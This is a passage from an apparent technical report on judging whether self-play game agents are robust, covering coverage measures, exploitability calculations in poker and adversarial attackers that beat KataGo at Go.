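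A developer who controls both sides can make a stronger check. First, solve the known part as a game of its own, counting every exit as a loss for the first player. This gives an equilibrium (μ, ν) with value v. Next, compute p, the highest probability with which any first-player policy leaves the known set against ν. In the full game, with results from 0 to 1,

V(any policy, ν) ≤ v + p
V(μ, any policy) ≥ v

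The first line holds because exits can add at most p to the first player's result. The second holds because μ guarantees at least v in the known part, even with every exit counted as a loss. So the gap between the two best-response values is at most p, plus any error in the model.

This check avoids the circularity of unilateral coverage because it considers deviations from policies the developer has already computed rather than from an unknown equilibrium. It is similar to Zhang and Sandholm's certificates, which also bound what a player could gain in the unexplored part of a game.

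### Why the visit counts are unusable in Go

R-max marks a combination of actions as known after about

(4 · N · T · R_max / ε)³

visits, where N is the number of positions, T the number of steps the policy needs to approach its long-run average, R_max the highest reward and ε the permitted error. The binary tree has 2,047 positions in total. With T = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula requires about 5 × 10¹⁷ visits to each combination. For Go, with 2.1 × 10¹⁷⁰ positions and T = 722, it requires about 2 × 10⁵²⁴.

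These figures are far higher than necessary. The formula allows for random transitions, whereas a Go program can compute from the rules exactly where each move leads. Other algorithms also need far fewer visits. R-max's total grows with the fourth power of N, while the best possible total, Steier reports, grows only in proportion to N. But no method that learns about each position separately can do better than that, which rules out such methods for Go.

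The criterion could work in large games only if experience of one position also made similar positions known. A paper by Langford and colleagues presents metric-E³, a version for problems with a natural distance between states, in which data from nearby states yield an accurate local model. The resources it needs depend on how many neighbourhoods are needed to cover the space, rather than directly on the number of states. Go has no obvious distance of this kind. Moving one stone by one point can decide whether a ladder on the other side of the board works, so two almost identical positions may need very different moves.

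### Averaging the ratios

The coverage coefficient depends entirely on the worst position, even if the policy hardly ever goes there. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, propose *L1-Coverage*, which averages the ratios over the positions that the policy visits. For one policy π it is

L(π) = Σ d_π(s) · [d_π(s) / (q(s) + η · d_π(s))]

where η is a small number that keeps any single ratio from exceeding 1/η. The L1-Coverage of a dataset is the largest value of L(π) over all policies.

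For example, an opponent's games might reach position A 99 percent of the time and position B 1 percent of the time, while the training games reach A 90 percent of the time and B 0.001 percent. The coverage coefficient is 1,000 because the opponent's games reach B 1,000 times as often as the training games do. With η = 0, L1-Coverage for this opponent is 0.99²/0.9 + 0.01²/0.00001, or about 11. With η = 0.01, it is about 2.

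The lower figure gives a tighter bound on the probability that the opponent reaches an unseen position. When η = 0, this probability is at most √(L · M) by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the missing mass is 0.003, the bound is 18 percent, whereas a coefficient of 1,000 gave no limit.

Amortila and colleagues prove a similar bound for errors in general:

average error under π ≤ 2√(L · average squared error on the data) + L · η · B

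where L is the L1-Coverage of the dataset and B is the largest possible error. The last term is the price of ignoring positions where the data are thin. In the binary tree with evenly spread data, L is still 1,024 when η = 0, because each policy can put all its weight on one leaf. Setting η = 0.01 reduces L to 91, but the last term is then 91 percent of the largest possible error, so the bound is almost useless. Averaging helps when opponents reach badly covered positions only occasionally, but not when they can steer there every time.

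L1-Coverage can also serve as a training objective. One algorithm by Amortila and colleagues trains a policy to reach positions that earlier policies rarely visited relative to a reference distribution, adds that policy to a collection, and repeats. Each round is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, so existing software can solve it. They proved that the best achievable L1-Coverage is never higher than the coverability, and in their experiments the objective led standard algorithms to explore widely.

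### Exploring without a reward

These algorithms belong to *reward-free exploration*, in which an agent collects data before the developer chooses a reward to optimise. The aim is a dataset good enough to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward the developer chooses.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses ZeroRmax, a version of R-max, using the *escape probability*, the chance that a policy visits an unknown state. Few episodes can have a high escape probability, because each one is likely to reach an unknown state, and a state becomes known after a limited number of visits. Eventually, even the policy most likely to reach an unknown state has little chance of doing so. From then on, a model of the known states is accurate for any policy and any reward.

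This kind of exploration is useful in self-play even though the reward is usually fixed, because two copies that explore as a team can reach any position the rules allow, including those that one copy would avoid if both were trying to win. The resulting data are useful against opponents with unusual preferences. However, according to Steier, exploring this way multiplies the data needed by the number of states when the agent learns about each state separately.

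### Coverage objectives and checks from 2026

Developers may care more about some positions than others, and may want anything from good average coverage to a worst-case guarantee. Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, combine these aims in one family of objectives. The developer gives each combination of state and action a weight w for its importance. If d is the share of visits it has received, the value of visiting it a little more often is

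(w / d)^ρ

With ρ = 1, the method matches visits to the weights, as measured by relative entropy. With ρ = 2, it minimises an average of the ratios w/d, and as ρ grows it concentrates on the largest ratio. If one combination has received half its intended visits and another a tenth, the second gets 5 times as much priority as the first at ρ = 1, 25 times at ρ = 2 and nearly 10 million times at ρ = 10.

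Unlike the optimal policy's visit frequencies, these weights are known, so a developer can compute the ratios during training. However, the quality of the result depends on the quality of the weights, and the algorithm assumes that the transition probabilities are known and that policies can visit every combination regularly. A board game's rules provide the transition probabilities, but Go again has far too many combinations.

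*Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (Blanchet, Hao and Xu, 2026) builds a coverage check into the training run. The paper covers systems that change continuously with some randomness, such as queues, where the effect of an action depends on a few unknown parameters multiplied by known features. Each time the amount of data doubles, the learner tests whether the data vary enough to estimate every parameter. If so, it fits a model and follows the best policy it finds; otherwise, it returns to a fixed exploration policy until the next check.

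The test computes the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the features. If two features were always equal in the data, for example, the learner couldn't tell which one caused an effect, and the eigenvalue would be zero. The matrix has one row per parameter, so it stays small even if there are infinitely many states. Blanchet and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the total loss over K episodes grows only slightly faster than log K.

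That guarantee depends on knowing the right features and having an exploration policy that varies all of them. Neither is available for a typical neural network that plays Go. Che's table also shows that passing the eigenvalue test is not always enough in other settings, because data that vary in every direction can still be insufficient for reinforcement learning, even if the features can represent the value of every policy.

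### Which quantities a developer can compute

| Quantity | Can a developer compute it? |
|---|---|
| Coefficient for the optimal or equilibrium policy | No, because the policy is unknown |
| Coefficient for one available opponent | Only roughly, because rare positions decide it |
| Coefficient for all policies | In small games, or as an upper limit from the lowest move probability |
| Coverability | From the rules of a small game, but not from the training data |
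| L1-Coverage | For all policies, only with a known or learned model of the game |
| Exit probability of the known set | Yes, if the known positions are few enough to list |
| Smallest eigenvalue of the features | Yes, if the features are fixed in advance |

Estimating the ratios directly is infeasible in large games. Li notes that an agent may never encounter the same state twice, in which case every state is recorded either once or not at all, and comparing these frequencies gives no information about the true ratios. Steier recommends substitutes, such as estimated density ratios, and advises developers not to deploy a policy when these indicate poor coverage.

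Data can still prove that coverage is bad. Rearranging the bound on unseen positions gives

C ≥ P(the opponent reaches U) / M

If an available opponent takes the agent to an unseen position in 30 percent of games, and the missing mass in self-play is 0.3 percent, the coefficient for that opponent is at least 100. A low result for one opponent doesn't prove that the coefficient is low for every opponent, since another may take the agent to unseen positions more often.

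## Measuring exploitability instead of counting situations

Exploitability is how much more a policy loses against its best-responding opponent than it would in equilibrium play, so it takes every possible opponent into account. If it is zero, no opponent can profit from a gap in the agent's training, no matter how few positions the training visited.

A small value also limits how costly any single gap can be. Suppose the agent misplays a certain position, and an opponent who otherwise follows an equilibrium policy reaches it in a fraction p of games. Let Δ be the extra amount the opponent can win there by exploiting the mistake. This opponent gains at least pΔ per game, and no opponent can gain more than the exploitability ε, so

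Δ ≤ ε / p

If ε is 0.001 and the opponent reaches the position in one game out of ten, the agent loses at most 0.01 per visit from its mistake there. If the position needs a rare deal of the cards and comes up once in 10,000 games, the limit is 10, so the agent may be playing terribly there. A count of visited positions would give both gaps the same weight.

### What low exploitability leaves open

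An agent with zero exploitability may still win very little from weak opponents. A player who chooses rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each can't lose on average, but only breaks even against someone who always plays rock. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in Leduc poker, a research game with six cards. Against a weak learned agent, a policy very close to equilibrium won only 30 percent of what a best response would have won.

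Exploitability also ignores positions that the agent's own policy never reaches, so it is the wrong measure for a program that reviews other people's games.

Exploitability is a coarse measure in chess and Go. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent with one losing line is exactly as exploitable as an agent that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. The measure is more informative in poker, where the result is an average over many deals and a small mistake produces a small loss.

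### Walking the game tree

Once the agent's policy is fixed, its opponent faces a single-player problem, which a program can solve by working backwards from the end of the game. If the game has hidden information, the opponent must choose the same action in all positions that look the same to it.

In a small poker game, each player puts one chip in the pot. The agent receives a high or a low card with equal probability, and the opponent always has a middle card. The agent may bet one more chip, and the opponent then calls or folds. If the agent doesn't bet, the higher card wins. Suppose the agent always bets with a high card and bluffs half the time when it has a low card.

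The agent then bets with a high card in 50 percent of games and with a low card in 25 percent. Averaged over all games, the opponent's results are:

- Calling every bet: 0.25 × 2 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5
- Folding to every bet: −0.75
- Winning one chip when the agent has a low card and doesn't bet: +0.25

The best response is to call, for a total of −0.25. In equilibrium the agent bluffs with only a third of its low cards, and the opponent averages −0.33. The agent's exploitability is therefore about 0.08 chips per game. An opponent who could see the agent's card would fold against high cards, call the bluffs and average +0.25. A program that computed the best response without the restriction would therefore greatly overstate the agent's exploitability.

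For a long time this calculation seemed impossible for real poker. In heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form with fixed bet sizes, visiting every state once would take ten years even at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, made it practical with four changes:

1. The program walks through the public events only, meaning the bets and the shared cards, and handles all private hands together. A player can hold up to 1,326 different pairs of cards, so this avoids looking up the same part of the agent's policy up to 1,326 times. The researchers estimated that it made the calculation about 110 times faster.
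2. At the end of a hand, the program sorts the private hands by strength, so that it doesn't have to compare every possible pair of hands. This step became 7.7 times faster.
3. It treats situations that differ only in the names of the suits as one, which makes the tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the agent's policy treats them alike too.
4. It splits the rest into 24,570 parts that separate processors can solve at the same time.

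The whole calculation took 76 processor-days, or just over a day on 72 processors. The answer is exact apart from rounding.

### Heads-up limit hold'em

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues used this calculation to check their solution of the game. The game has 3.16 × 10¹⁷ possible states and 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points, or 1.38 × 10¹³ decision points after merging equivalent suits.

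Their algorithm, CFR+, is a form of self-play that goes through the entire game tree in every iteration. At each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned than the policy did. This total is called the action's *regret*. CFR+ resets negative regrets to zero and chooses actions in proportion to their regrets. Because of the reset, an action that has looked bad for a long time comes back into use as soon as it does better than the policy.

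The program ran for 1,579 iterations on 200 computers, which took 68.5 days and 900 years of processor time. It had visited every decision point by the end of the first iteration. The other 1,578 iterations added nothing to a count of visited situations, but they brought the exploitability down.

The final exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, where the big blind is the unit of stakes. A player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths. The equilibrium value of the game must lie between the two players' best-response values, so the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths per hand under perfect play.

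Bowling and colleagues called the game "essentially weakly solved", and gave the word "essentially" a precise meaning. Imagine an opponent who knows the best response and plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. That is about 61 million hands. The result of one hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the smallest edge that such a lifetime of play could reliably detect is

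1.64 × 5 / √61,320,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

where 1.64 standard deviations correspond to 95 percent confidence. If the opponent's true edge is below one thousandth of a big blind, the opponent still has at least a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of perfect exploitation.

This guarantee applies to the average over all hands. An opponent holds two aces in one hand out of 221, so by the inequality above, the program could lose up to about 0.22 big blinds more than necessary in each of those hands.

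### Why match results are a poor substitute

Before 2011, poker researchers judged their programs mainly by tournaments. The extended version of *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) compared earlier programs' exploitability with their losses in matches against Cepheus, the near-perfect program from 2015. Both are measured in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

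| Program | Exploitability | Loss against Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than its predecessor, even though its exploitability was far higher. Its developers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed more detail but removed the guarantee on worst-case performance. Cepheus isn't designed to exploit weaknesses, so a match against it reveals little about them. Because of luck, an ordinary match of 100,000 hands also has a margin of error of 31 thousandths, which is larger than any of the losses in the table.

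The least exploitable program doesn't win every kind of tournament. Johanson and colleagues calculated an exploitability of 399 for PULPO, the program that won the 2010 competition for taking the most money from the other entrants. Its designers had deliberately accepted a larger worst-case loss in exchange for larger wins against weak programs.

A developer can also compute exploitability correctly for the wrong game. Most poker programs of that period trained on a simplified version of hold'em that grouped similar hands together. As training continued, exploitability kept falling in the simplified game, but in the full game it fell quickly at first and then slowly rose, because the policies were overfitting to the simplified version. A developer who evaluates a driving agent only in the simulator that trained it runs a similar risk.

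### The double oracle method

Computing a best response also shows a developer what to train on next. The *double oracle* method comes from McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*. They wanted a robot to cross a building while an opponent chose where to place hidden cameras. The method keeps a population of policies for each player:

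1. Start with one policy for each player.
2. Solve the small game in which both players may choose only from their populations. The result is a pair of mixtures, μ and ν.
3. For each player, find the best response to the other's mixture among all policies in the full game.
4. Compute the gap V(BR, ν) − V(μ, BR). If it is small enough, stop. Otherwise, add the best responses to the populations and return to step 2.

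The gap in step 4 is the combined exploitability of the two mixtures in the full game, so when the method stops, it has proved how exploitable they are together. If the number of policies is finite, the method must stop, at the latest when the populations contain every policy. McMahan and colleagues found that it usually stops much sooner. With 328 possible camera placements, it needed 47 rounds. On a finer map with 92 placements, it needed 30 rounds and 18 seconds, while solving the whole game directly took over two hours, partly because the direct method ran low on memory.

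In rock-paper-scissors the method has to collect every policy:

| Round | Population | Equilibrium among its members | Best response in the full game | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None is better | 0 |

### When the search misses scissors

In large games, nobody can compute the best response in step 3 exactly. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a neural network to approximate it. Their method, *policy-space response oracles* or PSRO, otherwise follows the same loop. It estimates the payoffs between members by having them play each other, which takes more computation as the population grows. Two populations of 50 policies have 2,500 pairings, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026)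 identifies these games as the part of the method that takes the most computation.

*Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) describes each round of PSRO as refining the population's "strategic coverage". But a learned best response may be far from the true one, in which case meeting the stopping rule proves nothing.

Suppose the learning algorithm in round 2 fails to discover scissors. No algorithm would miss it in rock-paper-scissors, but the equivalent in Go might be a plan of 40 precise moves that pays off only at the end. The best response the algorithm finds to paper is paper, which ties, so the measured exploitability is 0, the population looks settled, and training stops. An outside opponent who plays scissors would then win every time, so the true exploitability is 1, the highest possible.

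If the developer knew that the learned response always scored within δ of the true best response, a measured gain of ε would prove that exploitability is at most ε + δ. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide such a δ. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning isn't guaranteed to find a good best response, especially in complex tasks. When PSRO stops, the developer has learned only that this algorithm found no improvement with this amount of training.

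The choice of training opponents also matters. In rock-paper-scissors, if the equilibrium among the population's members is always to play paper, the next policy trains only against paper and may forget how to play against rock. Lanctot and colleagues warn that responses to an equilibrium can't generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium policy reaches. As a compromise, they give every member of the population a minimum probability of being the training opponent. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that even with exact best responses, the guarantee covers only two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

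### How much of the strategy space a population spans

Since the stopping rule is unreliable, researchers have looked for ways to measure the population itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proposes *effective diversity*:

d = Σ pᵢ pⱼ · max(φ(i, j), 0)

where φ(i, j) is the average amount that policy i wins from policy j, p is the equilibrium among the members, and the sum runs over all pairs. Policies that the equilibrium never uses have no effect, so a developer can't raise the score by adding a hundred bad policies.

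With rock, paper and scissors in the population, three of the nine equally likely pairings are wins, so d is 1/3. With only rock and paper, the equilibrium is paper alone, so d is 0. But d is also 0 when the population contains a policy that beats every other policy in the game. A score of zero can therefore mean either that the population has solved the game or that it has missed an entire family of strategies.

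The same paper defines a population's *gamescape*, which represents all the ways of playing that mixtures of its members can produce. Adding a policy that beats the population's equilibrium always enlarges the gamescape. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) adds a diversity bonus to the best-response step and proves that this also enlarges the gamescape. It reports lower exploitability than competing methods with a population of 50 policies.

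The proof concerns the size of the gamescape, while the lower exploitability is an experimental result. A larger gamescape doesn't guarantee lower exploitability. For example, adding paper to a population of only rock enlarges the gamescape, but the exploitability of the population's equilibrium stays at 1.

Researchers don't agree on what diversity means. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) distinguishes between differences in how policies behave, measured by their visit distributions, and differences in how they perform against opponents. For example, two chess programs can visit very different positions but lose to the same attack.

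How large a population must be depends on which of the game's strategies beat which others. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2022), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, mention Czarnecki and colleagues' description of real games as a spinning top. Height represents skill, and policies at the same height form a layer and beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. If higher policies always beat lower ones and the population contains an entire layer, only a policy from a higher layer can beat every member, so training against all of them forces an improvement. With a smaller population, training may just go around the cycle.

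This explains why keeping old versions of an agent as opponents can help, and why it may help most at intermediate skill, where the top is widest. But it doesn't give a developer a number to aim for, because nobody can count the policies in one layer of Go.

Wang and colleagues recommend finding the mixture of the population's members that is least exploitable in the full game, and using its exploitability as the measure. They call this mixture the *minimum-regret constrained profile*, or MRCP. Its exploitability never rises when the population grows, and it reaches zero exactly when the population contains all the strategies needed for an equilibrium.

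For a population of rock and paper, the best mixture is one third rock and two thirds paper. Paper and scissors each win 1/3 on average against it, which makes it much safer than the population's own equilibrium, pure paper, which loses 1 to scissors. However, a developer would need to know about scissors already to find this mixture. In general, computing the MRCP requires a best-response calculation for every mixture considered, so it is feasible mainly in small games.

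An example from Wang and colleagues shows how easily other measures mislead. Among its three policies, B beats A by 0.1 and C by 2, while C beats A by 3, so B is the equilibrium policy. The table shows how much a best-responding opponent would win from different mixtures of each population.

| Population | Equilibrium among its members | Equal mixture | Best mixture (MRCP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 |
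| A, C | 2 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

Suppose two training methods have both produced A and C, and a researcher evaluates the first by its equilibrium and the second by its equal mixture. The second appears to have explored better, scoring 1.5 to the first's 2, although the populations are identical. Wang and colleagues found this kind of comparison in several earlier papers. They recommend evaluating every method with the same measure, regardless of which measure each method used during training.

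### A learned best response gives a lower bound

For a large game with a single finished agent, the usual approach is to train an attacker and report how much it wins. The attacker is one possible opponent, and the best response does at least as well as any of them. For an agent with policy μ and any attacker α,

V* − V(μ, α) ≤ V* − V(μ, BR)

The left side is the loss the developer can measure if the value of the game is known, and the right side is the agent's true exploitability. Because the measured loss is only a lower bound on exploitability, a large loss proves that the agent is exploitable, but a small loss doesn't rule out high exploitability.

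Timbers and colleagues tested how close such a bound comes to the true exploitability. Their attacker uses tree search and a neural network trained much like AlphaZero's, and it can use the agent's policy to infer which hidden cards the agent is likely to hold. They ran it against simple policies with known exploitability, in small games and in a version of no-limit hold'em with four betting options.

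| Game | Agent under attack | Share of true exploitability found |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | Learned agent | 97% |
| Leduc poker | Learned agent | 93% |
| Leduc poker | Random moves | 86% |
| No-limit hold'em | Random moves | 99% |
| No-limit hold'em | Always folds | 100% |
| No-limit hold'em | Always calls | 69% |

Most of these results are good, but the attacker missed nearly a third of what it could have won from an agent that calls every bet, one of the simplest possible opponents. An older method, *local best response*, combines a shallow search with a poker-specific rule of thumb. It won 99 percent of the possible winnings against that agent but only 65 percent against an agent that moves at random. Since every attacker gives a valid lower bound on exploitability, a developer can run several and keep the highest figure.

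Timbers and colleagues note that local best response sometimes wins less when it can choose from more bet sizes, although a true best response could never do worse with more options.

The chess experiment by Timbers and colleagues shows how a lower bound on exploitability can miss an agent's weaknesses entirely. The attacker learned to beat a version of their AlphaZero-style agent that had trained for 50,000 batches, but won no games against versions with 100,000 or more. Those later versions were still far from perfect, since even the finished agent couldn't beat Stockfish above level 5. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it started from a random network and never won a game. They suggest starting it from a network that has already learned to predict games between the agent and itself. Against their Go agent, the same method found a reliable exploit.

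Calculating the best response exactly is better than learning it, where that is possible. In Leduc poker, the exact best response took 30 microseconds and the learned one took 150 seconds. In chess and Go, one attacker used 68 of Google's specialised processors for a day.

Timbers and colleagues propose measuring an agent's strength by how much training an attacker needs to exploit it. This would distinguish a chess agent with one obscure losing line from one that always resigns. In Go, the attacker had to train much longer when the agent searched more before each move. A low exploitability score therefore means little unless the developer also reports how long the attacker trained and how it started.

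Papers don't always make clear which kind of calculation produced their figures. The win rates of the trained opponents in *GARIP*, for example, are only lower bounds on exploitability. Wang and colleagues describe another common shortcut, which is to pool the policies from all the methods being compared and find the best response within that pool. This takes little compute and gives every method the same test, but it can find only weaknesses that one of the methods has already learned to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, a population that always plays paper gets a perfect score if none of the methods learned to play scissors.

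## Training an attacker to look for gaps

A trained attacker can find errors that nobody knew to look for, whereas Silver's 100 positions contained only errors that the AlphaGo team had already noticed. The attacker's win rate is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability, but the developer can see from its games where the agent goes wrong. Researchers have studied such attackers most thoroughly with KataGo, the open-source Go program. KataGo is far stronger than any human, yet it lost almost every game to an attacker that plays like a beginner.

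### How to train an attacker

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, adapted AlphaZero's training method as follows:

1. Freeze the agent. The researchers may run its network on any position, but they don't use its internal parameters.
2. Have the attacker play only against the frozen agent, and train it only on its own moves, so that it learns to beat the agent instead of imitating it.
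3. During the attacker's search, use the agent's network to predict the agent's replies.
4. Begin with a weak version of the agent, and switch to a stronger one each time the attacker wins often enough.
5. Report the attacker's win rate together with the compute its training took, as a share of the compute used to train the agent.

AlphaZero's search chooses moves for both sides in the same way, but the attacker's search draws the agent's moves from the agent's own network. The attacker can therefore find a plan that a good reply would refute, if the agent's network gives that reply a low probability. The network predicts the agent's moves imperfectly because the real agent also searches before it moves. The attacker could simulate that search too, but if the agent runs 1,000 simulations per move, each prediction would take about 1,000 times as much computation.

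Wang and colleagues' attacker began with random parameters, as Timbers and colleagues' unsuccessful chess attacker did, but its first opponent was an early KataGo network that played without search. It then faced ten stronger networks in turn, and finally the strongest of them with more and more search, from 2 simulations per move to 131,072. It moved to the next stage when it won more than half its games, or three quarters in the later stages.

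An attacker might also beat the agent by being the better player, which would be little evidence of gaps in the agent's training. Wang and colleagues therefore checked whether weak players could beat the attacker. If they can, the attacker must be beating the agent by exploiting a specific weakness.

### The dispute over the first attack

The first attacker trained with 0.13 percent of KataGo's compute and won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It took one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules, an area earns no points if it contains enemy stones, so KataGo lost.

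Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead and removed them, giving KataGo an easy win. Some observers therefore suggested that KataGo had passed because it had learned to play by human conventions, or because of its settings.

Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off the features for human-style play, and that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, among others. Its network also receives the rules as an input. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times while estimating its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent. This is good evidence that KataGo makes a real error under the match rules, although the error would not matter to people who use it under human rules.

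The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the first attacker lost every game. They trained a new attacker against this patched version, and it won by capturing a large group of stones. Such a capture decides the game under any scoring rules, which makes the dispute less important. The new attacker also beat the unpatched version.

The patch also created a weakness. In some standoffs, the player who moves first loses stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo had to move instead, so it lost stones. Another attacker learned to set up these standoffs. It consistently beat the patched version but lost to the original.

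### The cyclic attack

The new attacker builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones join up in a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo usually has plenty of time to save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside, which even an amateur would do. But it typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

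This attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations ("visits") per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans. With 10 million simulations per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Wang and colleagues also took five positions in which KataGo had made its decisive mistake and gave it a billion simulations, but it chose a losing move in all five.

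Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo and less than 2 percent as many games. The attacker ranked as a novice on a public Go server.

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker's search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of its actual opponent's.

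Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and coauthor of the paper, learned the strategy from the attacker's games. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot, and won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have since used the strategy against several more programs.

The weakness was already known to some extent. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, recalled that it first came to light around 2020 or 2021 and that the other programs he tested had it too. The attacker showed how reliably an opponent could create positions that exposed it.

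### Practising the positions that KataGo lost

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. By May 2023 the original attacker had stopped winning, except when KataGo played with almost no search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 simulations.

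Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this work by training attackers against KataGo's network from December 2023. They started one from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, hoping it would find a different one. It did, and won 91 percent of games at 512 simulations.

In this "gift attack", KataGo gives up two stones and needs to recapture one. The rule against recreating an earlier board forbids the recapture, so one of the attacker's dead groups becomes alive again. Extra search helps KataGo much more against this attack than against the cyclic one. A second attacker still used cyclic groups and won 65 percent of games at 4,096 simulations.

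Wu added positions from both attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the gift attacker won none of 200 games, and the cyclic attacker's win rate had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. But Tseng and colleagues trained another cyclic attacker, which built larger, oblong rings and won 56 percent of games against the May network at 65,536 simulations. Its additional training took less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo.

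### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues also tried to continue training until there were no attacks left to find. They trained a defender against the latest attacker, trained the attacker against the new defender, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round the defender played 18 percent of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.

Each defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning more than 95 percent of games with 256 simulations, but it rarely reached 100 percent, even though the attacker's strategy was very poor by normal standards. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders.

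The last attacker, which no defender had trained against, won 42 percent of games at 65,536 simulations. The researchers then trained a new attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. With less than 5 percent of the compute used to train the final defender, it won 81 percent of games at 512 simulations, but only 4 percent at 4,096. It too learned a cyclic attack, which also threatens to split the ring, and the defender protects the connection when it should be capturing stones.

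### A different kind of network

KataGo and the other programs that lost to the cyclic attack probably all used convolutional networks, which analyse the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails for large rings. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one through self-play to see whether it would avoid the problem.

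The transformer reached roughly the level of top professionals but lost 78 percent of games at 65,536 simulations to a retrained cyclic attacker. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 percent of games at 512 simulations. The weakness appeared early in the transformer's training and did not appear to shrink as the network grew stronger.

The researchers also built a cyclic position on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning. With 512 simulations, the transformer gave White an 80 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White dropped to 2 percent, which was correct.

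The table compares the main results. The last column includes the compute used for the network that the attacker started from.

| Agent | Attacker | Agent's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
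| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Fresh | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first row shows 10 percent instead of the 14 percent Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues estimated that KataGo's training used more compute.

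### Visiting is not learning

KataGo's training logs would have included cyclic positions from December 2022 on. By May 2024, KataGo had trained nearly five times as much since that change as it had by May 2023, but it still lost to a new version of the attack. The nine-round defender played almost a fifth of its games against cyclic attackers. A developer who counted "cyclic groups" as one situation would have marked it as covered for both agents.

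That unit is too coarse, because the networks learned to defend against particular variants and didn't generalize to others. To a human, the variants are all the same problem, and someone who can defend against one can defend against nearly all of them. A developer can test whether an agent generalizes by keeping some variants out of training and measuring how the agent handles them.

The gift attack shows that visiting similar positions in training can even teach a network the wrong response. Wu explained in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about Tseng and colleagues' results, that similar shapes often occur in ordinary games, where the rule about repeated boards makes no difference and the gift is harmless. When Wu changed the version of the rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. The network receives a list of the moves that the rule forbids, so it had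 the information it needed but had not learned to use it here.

### Why the weakness survived

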